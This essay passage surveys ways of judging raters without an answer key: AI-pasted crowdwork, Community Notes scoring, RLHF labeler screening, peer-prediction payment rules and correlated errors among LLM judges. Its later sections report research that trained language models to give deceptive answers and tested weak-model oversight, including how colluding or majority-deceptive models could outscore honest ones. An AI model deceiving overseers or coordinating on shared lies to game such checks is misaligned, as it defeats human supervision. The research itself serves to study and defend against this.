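Finally, the answer key may be wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) recruited labelers from Prolific, another platform for online studies, and required approval ratings of at least 95 percent. It tested whether people understood the task with four items on which earlier labelers had agreed strongly. This is a sensible way to find clear examples, but it makes the test another measure of peer agreement. If the earlier labelers had shared a misreading, people like Nadia would have failed. If one in ten answers in a key were wrong, a perfect labeler would score 90 percent,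 while someone who shared the key's mistake could score 100.

### Answers pasted from AI

Workers who paste in answers from a language model can undermine all of these checks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed some. Nine of the 155 researchers also admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

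Velutharambath and colleagues also cite studies of how many workers use language models. One estimated in 2023 that 30 to 40 percent of crowdworkers used them to produce text. In another, from 2025, 34 percent of people on Prolific said they had used one to answer open-ended questions.

Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI answers, 28 cited a typical AI writing style and 28 cited suspiciously fast work. Five used automated detectors, which are unreliable. Many had tried to prevent AI answers with warnings, attention checks or a block on copying and pasting. But AI answers can pass standard quality checks, and a determined worker can get around the block by retyping the question. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them.

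Fourteen of the researchers became suspicious because different workers gave very similar answers. The Dawid-Skene method would treat that similarity as a sign of accuracy. Suppose five people label every item, and each has a 34 percent chance of pasting in the same model's answer. At least three of the five answers would then come from the model on about 22 percent of the items, and the majority label for those items would be wrong whenever the model was wrong. The true figure is probably lower for simple labels, since the 34 percent refers to written answers and people use different models. But the organizer could not detect the problem from the agreement rates.

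### Community Notes

The social network X, formerly Twitter, relies on peer agreement in its Community Notes program. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. An algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes to show publicly, then uses the result to determine which raters to trust.

When the program adopted this approach in 2022, Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a "Rating Impact" of zero and need a score of five to write notes. Contributors gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual status, "Helpful" or "Not Helpful", and lose points when they don't.

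A related score decides whose ratings count. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, the program's documentation as of September 2025, defines it as

(s − 10h) ÷ t

Here t is the number of valid ratings a person has made, s is the number that matched the note's final status, and h is the number of times the person rated a note helpful when other raters overwhelmingly considered it harassment or abuse. The algorithm scores notes in two rounds, and the second round includes only people with a score of at least 0.66 and at least ten ratings. Someone who matched the final status on 21 of 30 valid ratings scores 0.70 and is included. Rating a single abusive note helpful would reduce their score to 0.37 and exclude them.

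A rating is valid only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note received its status. Raters therefore can't improve their scores by copying the results of old notes. The score resembles a track record in that raters commit to an answer before learning the outcome, but the outcome is a verdict by other raters. A high score shows that a rater can anticipate that verdict, much like a forecaster in reciprocal scoring, and not necessarily that they can tell which notes are true.

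### Agreement across viewpoints

The verdict is not a simple majority vote. According to X, a note appears only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core of the model, which explains each rating as

μ + h + i + f × g

The first two terms are the general level of ratings and the rater's generosity. The product f × g measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's, and i is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for the other terms. X displays a note if i is at least 0.4.

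Suppose 80 percent of raters belong to one political camp, with f = 1, and 20 percent to another, with f = −1. Let μ be 0.3, and assume everyone is equally generous. The large camp gives note A an average rating of 1, and the small camp gives it 0.2. Both camps give note B an average of 0.8.

| | Plain average | Viewpoint (g) | Helpfulness (i) | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.84 | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
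| Note B | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

Note A wins on the plain average because its supporters are more numerous. The model attributes much of that support to their viewpoint and displays only note B. (The real algorithm also pulls its estimates toward zero when it has little data.)

Note A would remain in "Needs More Ratings", and ratings of notes in that category don't affect anyone's score, so raters can't build a reputation just by agreeing with a large camp. The requirement reduces the influence of one camp's mistakes, but not of mistakes that both camps share.

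Raters still have a reason to go along with the verdict they expect. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after October 2022, shortly after Rating Impact began. The smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent. The share of its members' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters. A rater who wants a good score has reason to avoid such notes, just as a forecaster has reason to choose easy questions.

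The researchers also followed 1,202 people who were active both before and after the change. The correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Alimohammadi and colleagues see this as a sign that people in the minority were conforming. It could also mean that people had started to rate notes more on their merits, which was the program's goal. The study can't establish why behavior changed, because the platform relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time and there was no comparison group unaffected by the new rules.

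Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings a model can predict from their viewpoint and usual generosity. A consistent dissenter would keep their influence. In tests on later data, this weighting reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28 percent and the mean error by 6 percent.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object to treating consistency as quality, because a loyal partisan can be extremely consistent. They measure how closely each person's ratings follow a note's estimated helpfulness after removing the effects of viewpoint and generosity. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 American election, their method needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings than the existing algorithm to reach the same accuracy on heavily rated notes. Accuracy here means internal consistency,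 since nobody knows how helpful the notes truly are. In artificial data, where the researchers knew which raters were good, a randomly chosen good rater outscored a randomly chosen bad one more than 94 percent of the time.

In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the existing algorithm's accuracy depended heavily on the raters. When they were unbiased and everybody rated every note, the algorithm wrongly suppressed only about 1.3 percent of helpful notes. Real raters choose which notes to rate, and when simulated raters preferred to rate notes from their own side, the algorithm suppressed more helpful notes and let through more poor ones.

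Community Notes raters now also judge notes written by AI systems. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X began letting AI accounts write notes in late 2025, and 27 had enrolled by the time of the study. Their notes go through the same rating process as everyone else's.

### Choosing raters to train AI

AI labs had to work out how to choose labelers when they began training language models on human ratings. A labeler might have to say which of two summaries was better, and such questions seldom have an answer key. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired and trained its own labelers instead of using a site like Mechanical Turk.

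OpenAI screened the people who labeled data for InstructGPT, an early model that it trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how it recruited contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked the model's answers, and the researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement with their own labels on both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, for which the researchers looked for an average score of about 6 out of 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers treated these cutoffs as flexible and used their own judgment to make the final choice.

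This tested whether labelers agreed with their employer. It made sense for a company that wanted labelers to apply its standards, but it could not identify labelers who would notice something the researchers had missed. OpenAI also changed its standards. It told labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeler who kept following the old instructions would have looked less reliable without becoming less skilled.

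*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar approach that Meta used for a language model. Candidates took four tests, which included grammar, reading comprehension and writing. In one test, they had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 percent of the answers. In another, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to match the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26. A candidate who would agree with the team 90 percent of the time in the long run would have about an 81 percent chance of passing that test, compared with about 23 percent for one who would agree 80 percent of the time. The test could therefore separate these two candidates fairly well, but it measured only their agreement with the team.

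Much less is known about how the leading companies choose raters today. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The documents gave few details of how the companies selected and trained raters or how the raters' backgrounds might have affected the data, and the more recent ones contained less information about human feedback. The companies were also relying more on feedback generated by AI models. Outside the companies, researchers still use crowdworkers for similar jobs. Of the 100 experienced researchers whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed in 2025 and 2026, 58 had used crowdworkers' written answers to evaluate the output of AI models, and 38 had used them to train models.

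## Can raters be made honest when there is no answer key?

OpenAI and Meta used agreement with their own staff to decide whom to hire. An organizer can also use agreement to set pay, by giving raters a bonus whenever their answers match a colleague's. In 2004 von Ahn and Dabbish built a computer game on this principle. Two players saw the same picture and earned points if they described it the same way, which gave the researchers a cheap source of labels.

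*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways of paying for answers that nobody can check, and illustrates the problem with this game using a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognizes the species should just type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know it. The game rewards people for guessing what most others will say, so it discourages them from sharing specialist knowledge.

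Suppose 30 percent of the comments in a moderation queue are abusive. Each rater notices 60 percent of the abusive comments and mistakenly sees abuse in 10 percent of the harmless ones, so an honest rater flags 25 percent of the queue. Maya reads a comment that looks abusive to her. There is a 72 percent chance that she is right, but only a 46 percent chance that an honest colleague will flag it too. If her bonus depends on matching that colleague, she is more likely to earn it by calling the comment harmless. Once other raters do the same, flags become rarer and the incentive to go along with the majority grows.

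### Paying for predictions

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a way around this called peer prediction. The organizer treats Maya's answer as a prediction about her colleague's answer and scores the prediction. If she flags the comment, the organizer records a 46 percent chance that her colleague will flag it too. If she calls it harmless, the organizer records 18 percent, which is the right figure for someone who saw nothing wrong. Maya did see something wrong, so she does better by being honest. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is 0.25 if she flags the comment and 0.33 if she calls it harmless.

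This works only if her colleagues are honest too, and if the organizer knows how common abuse is and how often raters miss it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two options for an organizer who doesn't know these rates. The organizer can ask raters for them directly, or have each rater judge several items and look for patterns in the answers.

Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, takes the direct approach. Everyone gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The organizer rewards accurate predictions, and scores each answer by

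log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Raters therefore earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. Because Maya saw abuse in the comment, she expects 46 percent of raters to flag it. But she knows that the raters who missed the abuse will predict only 18 percent, so she expects the average prediction to be about 31 percent. She should therefore expect her own answer, "abusive," to be more common than predicted and "harmless" to be less common.

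The original version needs a large group because it compares predictions with the actual shares, though later versions work with two or three people. It also assumes that people would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Lehmann notes that people's starting beliefs often differ widely in practice.

Few participants could follow the formula, so researchers usually tell them that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works well. In one experiment, people answering a hypothetical question said they would donate 77 percent of their earnings, while people who really had to donate gave 44 percent. A third group, who also answered hypothetically but were told that honest answers would earn the most, said 47 percent.

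Such experiments mostly test whether people believe the researcher. The assurance that honesty scores best may also be false, since it depends on others being honest and on the theory's other assumptions. Weaver and Prelec found better evidence for the truth serum itself in an experiment where they gave no assurance and showed people their scores as they went along. Participants said which names they recognized from a list that included invented ones, and they claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey progressed.

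### Surprisingly popular answers

The same two questions can help an organizer choose an answer as well as pay for one. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) recommend choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 percent say yes, but on average the group expected 75 percent to say so. "No" then has 35 percent of the votes instead of the expected 25, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

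Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with two possible worlds, in which people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If it were, perhaps 90 percent would say yes. In the real world, where some people know the capital is Harrisburg, perhaps 60 percent do. People who know these two figures but are unsure which world they live in will predict a yes vote between 60 and 90 percent. The actual vote will be close to 60 percent, below nearly everyone's prediction, which indicates that Philadelphia is not the capital.

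They tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the questions where people stated their confidence, it made 24 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. Weighting by confidence can't correct the Philadelphia vote, because people on both sides were about equally sure.

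The surprisingly popular rule worked best on state capitals, where it cut errors by 48 percent. These questions suit it because a minority knows the right answer and also knows why most people will get it wrong. Art prices have a similar structure. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each leans toward a low price, and a majority vote amplifies that shared caution. Shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 percent to about 25 percent.

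On general knowledge questions, the rule cut errors by only 14 percent. For most of those questions, people predicted that answers would split fairly evenly, perhaps because they had no idea what others would say. If everyone predicts 50 percent, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority's answer. The rule also can't help if nobody in the group has the relevant evidence, or if the evidence is misleading.

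Choosing the surprisingly popular answer can even replace a correct majority with a mistaken minority. Suppose that 10 percent of a town's residents have read a false story that the reservoir is contaminated. They know that few others have seen it, so they predict that 10 percent of residents will call the water unsafe. Everyone else predicts 2 percent. The average prediction is 2.8 percent and the actual share is 10 percent, so the method picks "unsafe." Prelec and colleagues' proof excludes such cases by assuming that people know how common each answer would be if it were true and if it were false. That assumption fails here because most residents don't know that a false story is going around. An organizer who sees only votes and predictions can't distinguish the misled residents from a minority who correctly know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

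### Raters who coordinate

The main objection to peer prediction is that raters can earn more by ignoring the items. If all of Maya's colleagues call every comment harmless, she should too. Under the 2005 method, each rater's penalty would then be 0.03 per comment, compared with an average of 0.17 if they were all honest. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the answers contain no information about the comments.

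Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which people on Mechanical Turk played a simple peer prediction game over many rounds. They soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid better, while a group on flat pay was more honest. The setup favored flat pay because coordination was unusually easy and honesty took no effort. In a later experiment, participants had to guess which of two boxes was the right one, and could do unpaid tasks to see more evidence. They did the most extra work when paid for correct guesses, less when paid by a peer-based bet, and least on flat pay.

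Methods that use several items can make constant answers unprofitable. In a simplified version, Maya earns a dollar if her answer matches her colleague's on the same comment and loses a dollar if it matches the colleague's answer on an unrelated comment. If she flags the comment that looked abusive, her chances of a match are 46 percent on that comment and 25 percent on the unrelated one, so she gains 21 cents on average. If she calls it harmless, the chances are 54 and 75 percent, so she loses 21 cents on average. If both raters call everything harmless, they match on both comments, and the gain and loss cancel.

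Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this idea in 2013 for yes-or-no questions. Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues extended it to questions with more possible answers in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). They proved that under their method, Correlated Agreement, no equilibrium pays raters more than honesty does, and that answering without looking at the item pays strictly less. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the organizer must know which pairs of answers tend to occur together, such as four and five stars, but not how often they do. Shnayder and colleagues also give a version that estimates these pairs from the raters' answers.

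Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that such proofs assume each rater can learn only one thing about an item. Real raters can also notice, without effort, things that have little to do with the question. For example, students grading essays can glance at the length or count spelling mistakes.

Suppose half the comments in Maya's queue contain a word in capital letters, and all the raters flag exactly those. Their ratings always match on the same comment and match half the time on unrelated ones, so each rater earns 50 cents per comment. Honest raters would agree 73 percent of the time on the same comment and 62.5 percent on unrelated ones, so they would earn about 10 cents. Gao and colleagues prove that no method relying only on the raters' reports, without knowledge of how those reports should be distributed, can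 always prevent this. Such a method cannot distinguish the information the organizer wants from any other pattern the raters share.

### Checking a sample

Gao and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of items against the judgment of someone trustworthy, such as a teaching assistant. The organizer pays raters according to how well they match the trusted judgments on those items, and a flat amount for the rest. Raters don't know which items will be checked, so they have a reason to be careful with all of them.

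Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction on the unchecked items makes the organizer check more items, for all the methods they knew of that don't need advance knowledge of how raters' information is distributed. Suppose that reading a comment carefully takes effort a rater values at 20 cents and, if the comment is checked, earns $2 more on average than looking for capital letters. If the organizer pays a flat rate for unchecked comments, checking 10 percent of all comments is enough to make careful reading worthwhile.

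Suppose instead that raters are paid for agreeing with each other on unchecked comments, and everyone else is just looking for capital letters. A rater who reads carefully loses, say, 50 cents on each unchecked comment. The organizer now has to check 28 percent of comments before that rater would choose to read carefully. With flat pay, the organizer only has to persuade each rater that careful work pays regardless of what the others do.

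The result concerns the worst case, where raters can find a shared shortcut and are willing to use it. Raters who don't think to coordinate might do good work under either system. Gao and colleagues report that a peer-grading system with spot checks and flat pay worked well over three years in a large class.

Spot checks resemble known-answer items, but the organizer can get the answers after the raters respond, so raters have a harder time recognizing which items will be checked. The check can also come much later. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty even if there is only some chance that anyone will apply it. A journal that asked referees to forecast ten replications could therefore run just one, chosen at random, and pay the referees according to its result. But the organizer must be able to carry out the check, and the trusted judgments used as answers must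 not contain the same mistakes as the raters' judgments.

### Scores that rank raters fairly

A payment rule can encourage honesty without identifying the good raters. Liu and Chen note that a peer prediction score measures how a person's reports correlate with other people's, not how good the reports are. Scores can also depend heavily on luck, and a student whose work deserves a B would not be satisfied with an 80 percent chance of an A and a 20 percent chance of an F.

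In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) tested how well payment rules rank raters. They simulated classes of 500 students who graded one another's work from 0 to 10, with four graders for each submission. They also used peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. For each rule, they compared students' payments with how far the grades they gave were from the true ones.

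One of the simplest rules, essentially a proxy score based on each submission's average grade, ranked students best. In the simulation, its payments correlated almost perfectly with accuracy after enough assignments. Most of the peer prediction methods ranked students much less accurately, even though their designers had proved more about how they encourage honesty.

But the simple rule was also among the easiest to exploit. A student who thinks a paper deserves a 3, when the class average is 7, can report 5 and usually end up closer to the consensus. In the simulation, this hedging reliably improved a student's rank. The best compromise combined a peer prediction method with a statistical model of how students grade, including each student's generosity and reliability. It ranked students fairly well, and none of the dishonest strategies that Burrell and Schoenebeck tried gave students a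 meaningful advantage.

The near-perfect rankings depend on the simulation's assumption that each student's errors are independent of everyone else's. The Northwestern data can't fully show how well the rule works when students make the same mistakes, because its "true" grades came partly from an algorithm that used the peer grades.

### Peer prediction for AI models

Language models can answer thousands of questions and don't mind complicated payment rules, so peer prediction may suit them better than it suits people. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used it to evaluate and train models without an answer key. Their method gives models three roles. A source and a target each answer the same question, and a third model, which can be much weaker, tries to predict the target's answer. The source's score is

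log Pr(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

Suppose the weak model gives the target's answer a 10 percent probability at first and 30 percent after reading the source's answer. The source scores log(0.30) − log(0.10), or 1.10. If reading the source's answer had lowered the probability to 5 percent, the score would have been −0.69. Every model serves as both source and target, and its final score is the average over all pairings.

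The weak model sees three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, then the new question with only the source's answer. The software calculates the probability that the weak model gives to the target's exact words, so the weak model doesn't have to decide who is right.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule and that no other equilibrium gives a higher average score. If everyone is honest, a source's average score equals the mutual information between its answers and the target's, which measures how much one reveals about the other. A source can't increase that information by changing its answers, and may reduce it.

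The proof assumes that all the models, including the weak one, share a prior, meaning the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Models trained on different data won't share one. A second theorem allows for different priors if there are many models and their priors come from the same distribution. But the guarantee can require a very large number of models. Suppose a question has four options, the models' probabilities differ by a factor of at most 2.7, and one model's answer changes the probability of another's by at most the same factor. To be 95 percent sure that no model can gain more than 0.1 by lying, the formula requires about 1,500 models giving answers and 1,500 predicting them. The experiments used a handful of each, so their success is evidence that the method works in practice, but this guarantee does little to explain it.

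### Training and testing

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first taught a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, using 50,000 false but convincing answers. They then tried to reverse this by training the model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. The scores came from a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

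This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an LLM judge, even one with 7 billion parameters. However, the answers came from four copies of the same model, only one of which had instructions to deceive, so most answers were honest.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. LLM judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, presumably because they found the false answers more convincing than the true ones. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it generally improved as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak model relies heavily on the source because it can't work out the answer alone, so a misleading source does more damage to its predictions.

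The advantage disappeared when the predicting model was large. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of scoring model (parameters) | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

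All of these correlations are low, partly because an answer can only be right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. But with the largest scoring model, peer prediction tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones.

Even among small scoring models, the results were uneven. When honest and deceptive copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same questions, a 0.5-billion-parameter scorer ranked the honest copy higher 80 percent of the time, but a 3-billion-parameter scorer did so only 44 percent of the time. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 across mathematics topics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

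### Shared errors and collusion

In these theorems, an honest model reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose three of four models learned the same outdated drug dose and the fourth learned the correct one. The weak model initially assigns a 70 percent probability to any given model stating the outdated dose. Reading the outdated dose raises this to 80 percent, and reading the correct dose lowers it to 60 percent. Averaged over the other three models, the outdated models each score about −0.05 and the correct one scores −0.15. All four were honest, but the only correct one ranks last, as the labeler Nadia did among colleagues who had misread the instructions.

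A better predicting model might learn that whenever the fourth model gives a correct dose, the others give an outdated one. The correct answer would then help predict the others' answers as much as an outdated one does, but it still wouldn't score higher for being correct, because mutual information doesn't depend on truth. If all the models swapped yes and no on every question, and the predicting model knew about the swap, their scores would be exactly the same as if they had answered honestly. Liu and Chen make a similar point about earlier methods, which reward at least one dishonest equilibrium as much as honesty.

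The theorems also cover only the case where one model lies and the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, and ran some first tests with one, two or three deceptive models out of four. When a 7-billion-parameter model made the predictions, the deceptive models scored worse than the honest ones if there was only one, but better if there were two or three. When a 0.36-billion-parameter model made the predictions, the honest models still scored higher with two deceptive models, and results were mixed with three. In the tests with the smaller predictor, a deceptive model would usually have scored higher by switching to honesty while the others stayed as they were.

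The researchers also used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and models from different families, to check that the method wasn't just rewarding similarity to an honest majority. The small predicting models still did better than the large ones. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to.

None of these deceptive models was trying to coordinate, though. Each had learned or been instructed to give convincing false answers, but nothing made them choose the same ones. Models that agreed on a lie would be much better at predicting one another. They might not need to communicate, because training that rewards mutual predictability could lead them to a shared shortcut, such as basing their answers on the wording of the question. This is Gao and colleagues' capital-letters problem, and a weak predicting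 model may be unable to recognize the shortcut.

Qiu and colleagues advise choosing the predicting model by testing several candidates on a small set of questions with known answers. This step seems essential, since a 3-billion-parameter model can fail where smaller and larger ones succeed. An organizer who has such a set can also use it for spot checks. Neither use helps if the models deceive only on questions that people can't check.

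## What does agreement among AI judges show?

Most people who use LLM judges vet them with simpler methods than peer prediction. They compare a judge's verdicts with other models' verdicts, human ratings, or verifiable answers. Comparing models with each other costs the least, but the models may make the same mistakes.

### Agreement with people

The plainest measure is the share of items on which the judge and a human rater agree, but that share can be high by luck. Suppose the judge and the rater each approve 90 percent of answers and pick them at random. They will both approve 81 percent and both reject 1 percent, so they will agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

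(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If the two raters agree on 85 percent of answers, kappa is 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or 0.17. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a judge reliable if its kappa with human annotators is above 0.6 and its plain agreement is above 80 percent. This judge would meet only the threshold for plain agreement.

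*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges. Each model and three trained people scored 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right. The researchers first removed models whose scores correlated at less than 0.80 with the average human score, which left 36. A judge that marks everything slightly too low can still pass that test, so they then measured agreement with kappa. The average kappa between two people was 0.80. Twenty-three models agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with one another, and another four agreed with people more closely than that.

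This result is encouraging, but Han and colleagues gave every judge the correct answer to compare with. Checking an answer against an answer key is much easier than deciding whether it is right without one, and organizations often want an LLM judge because they have no answer key.

### What correlated errors cost

An organization that distrusts any single model can poll several. How much this helps depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose each of n judges has errors with variance s², and any two judges' errors correlate at r. The variance of their average error is

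s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m independent judges would have a variance of s² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at r = 0.5 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8r), or 1.8, independent judges. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to 1.98, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than 1 ÷ r, which is 2.

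In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96.

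The panel's majority was right on 72 percent of the 1,000 items. Kohli estimated that nine equally accurate judges making independent errors would have reached about 94 percent. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, although independent judges should almost never be unanimously wrong. The Dawid-Skene method and other ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

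Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because people often disagree about such sentences. If 55 of the 100 people chose one answer and 45 chose another, nine models that gave the second answer would all be marked wrong. The human experts in Cooke's panels made errors that were just as strongly correlated, though they were estimating quantities.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that enlarging the panel to 32 models barely helped. On similar questions, the 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. They did somewhat better at a different task, reproducing how people's answers divided among the options, where they were as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

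Li and colleagues also found that the most accurate models don't make the best panel. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two, all ranked in the top six, with models ranked 15th or lower. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and a measure of how varied their errors were rose by 25 to 56 percent. However, an organizer needs human answers to find out which models to swap.

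The correlations may be even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. At that level, the three would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of the correlation comes from the events, since a surprising outcome gives every forecaster a large error. The study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research and may be based on different kinds of questions.

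### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on a leaderboard called Helm, this happened 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched 33 percent of the time. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

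Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict simply because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 70 percent of the models that miss a question choose one tempting option, and the rest split 20 and 10 percent between the other two. Two models that miss the question independently will then choose the same wrong answer 54 percent of the time. Much of the overlap may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. The organizer has the same problem either way, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead the whole panel.

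On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer also raised the rate of matching errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, and on both leaderboards pairs of accurate models had more matching errors even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because accurate models will agree on the right answer when the key is wrong.

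*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of two models with a formula like Cohen's kappa, except that chance agreement depends on how accurate the models are. If two models are each right on 80 percent of questions with four options and their errors are unrelated, they would agree 65.3 percent of the time, which is 0.8 × 0.8 for shared right answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 for shared wrong ones. If they agree 75 percent of the time, their similarity is 0.28. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

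Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. A judge's scores correlated at 0.84 on average with its similarity to the model being judged. Accuracy explained some of this, since good judges resemble good models, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for it. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41 percent right and the Llama model got 51 percent.

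This can happen even if a judge doesn't recognize or prefer related models. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and it marks an answer right whenever it would have given the same one. A weaker model answers 60 correctly, all of them among the judge's 80. The judge and the model are both wrong on 20 questions and give the same wrong answer on 12 of them, so the judge scores the model at 72. A stronger model answers 90 correctly, including all of the judge's 80. It gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 6 of the 10 questions both get wrong, so the judge scores it at 86. The gap between the two models shrinks from 30 points to 14. Kim and colleagues found that judges on both leaderboards overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

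More capable models also seem to share more errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. They note that their evidence covers only multiple-choice questions and cannot show what causes the similarity.

### Newer judges

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether decision models make different mistakes from LLM judges. Decision models choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability for each, without writing out reasoning. The study compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive LLM judges released in 2026. All five rated essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria.

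On all seven sets of texts rated on a scale, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. For one set of chatbot replies, agreement measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more, averaged 0.66 between two judges and 0.31 between a judge and the human ratings. Errors in the human ratings could produce such a gap even if the judges were excellent.

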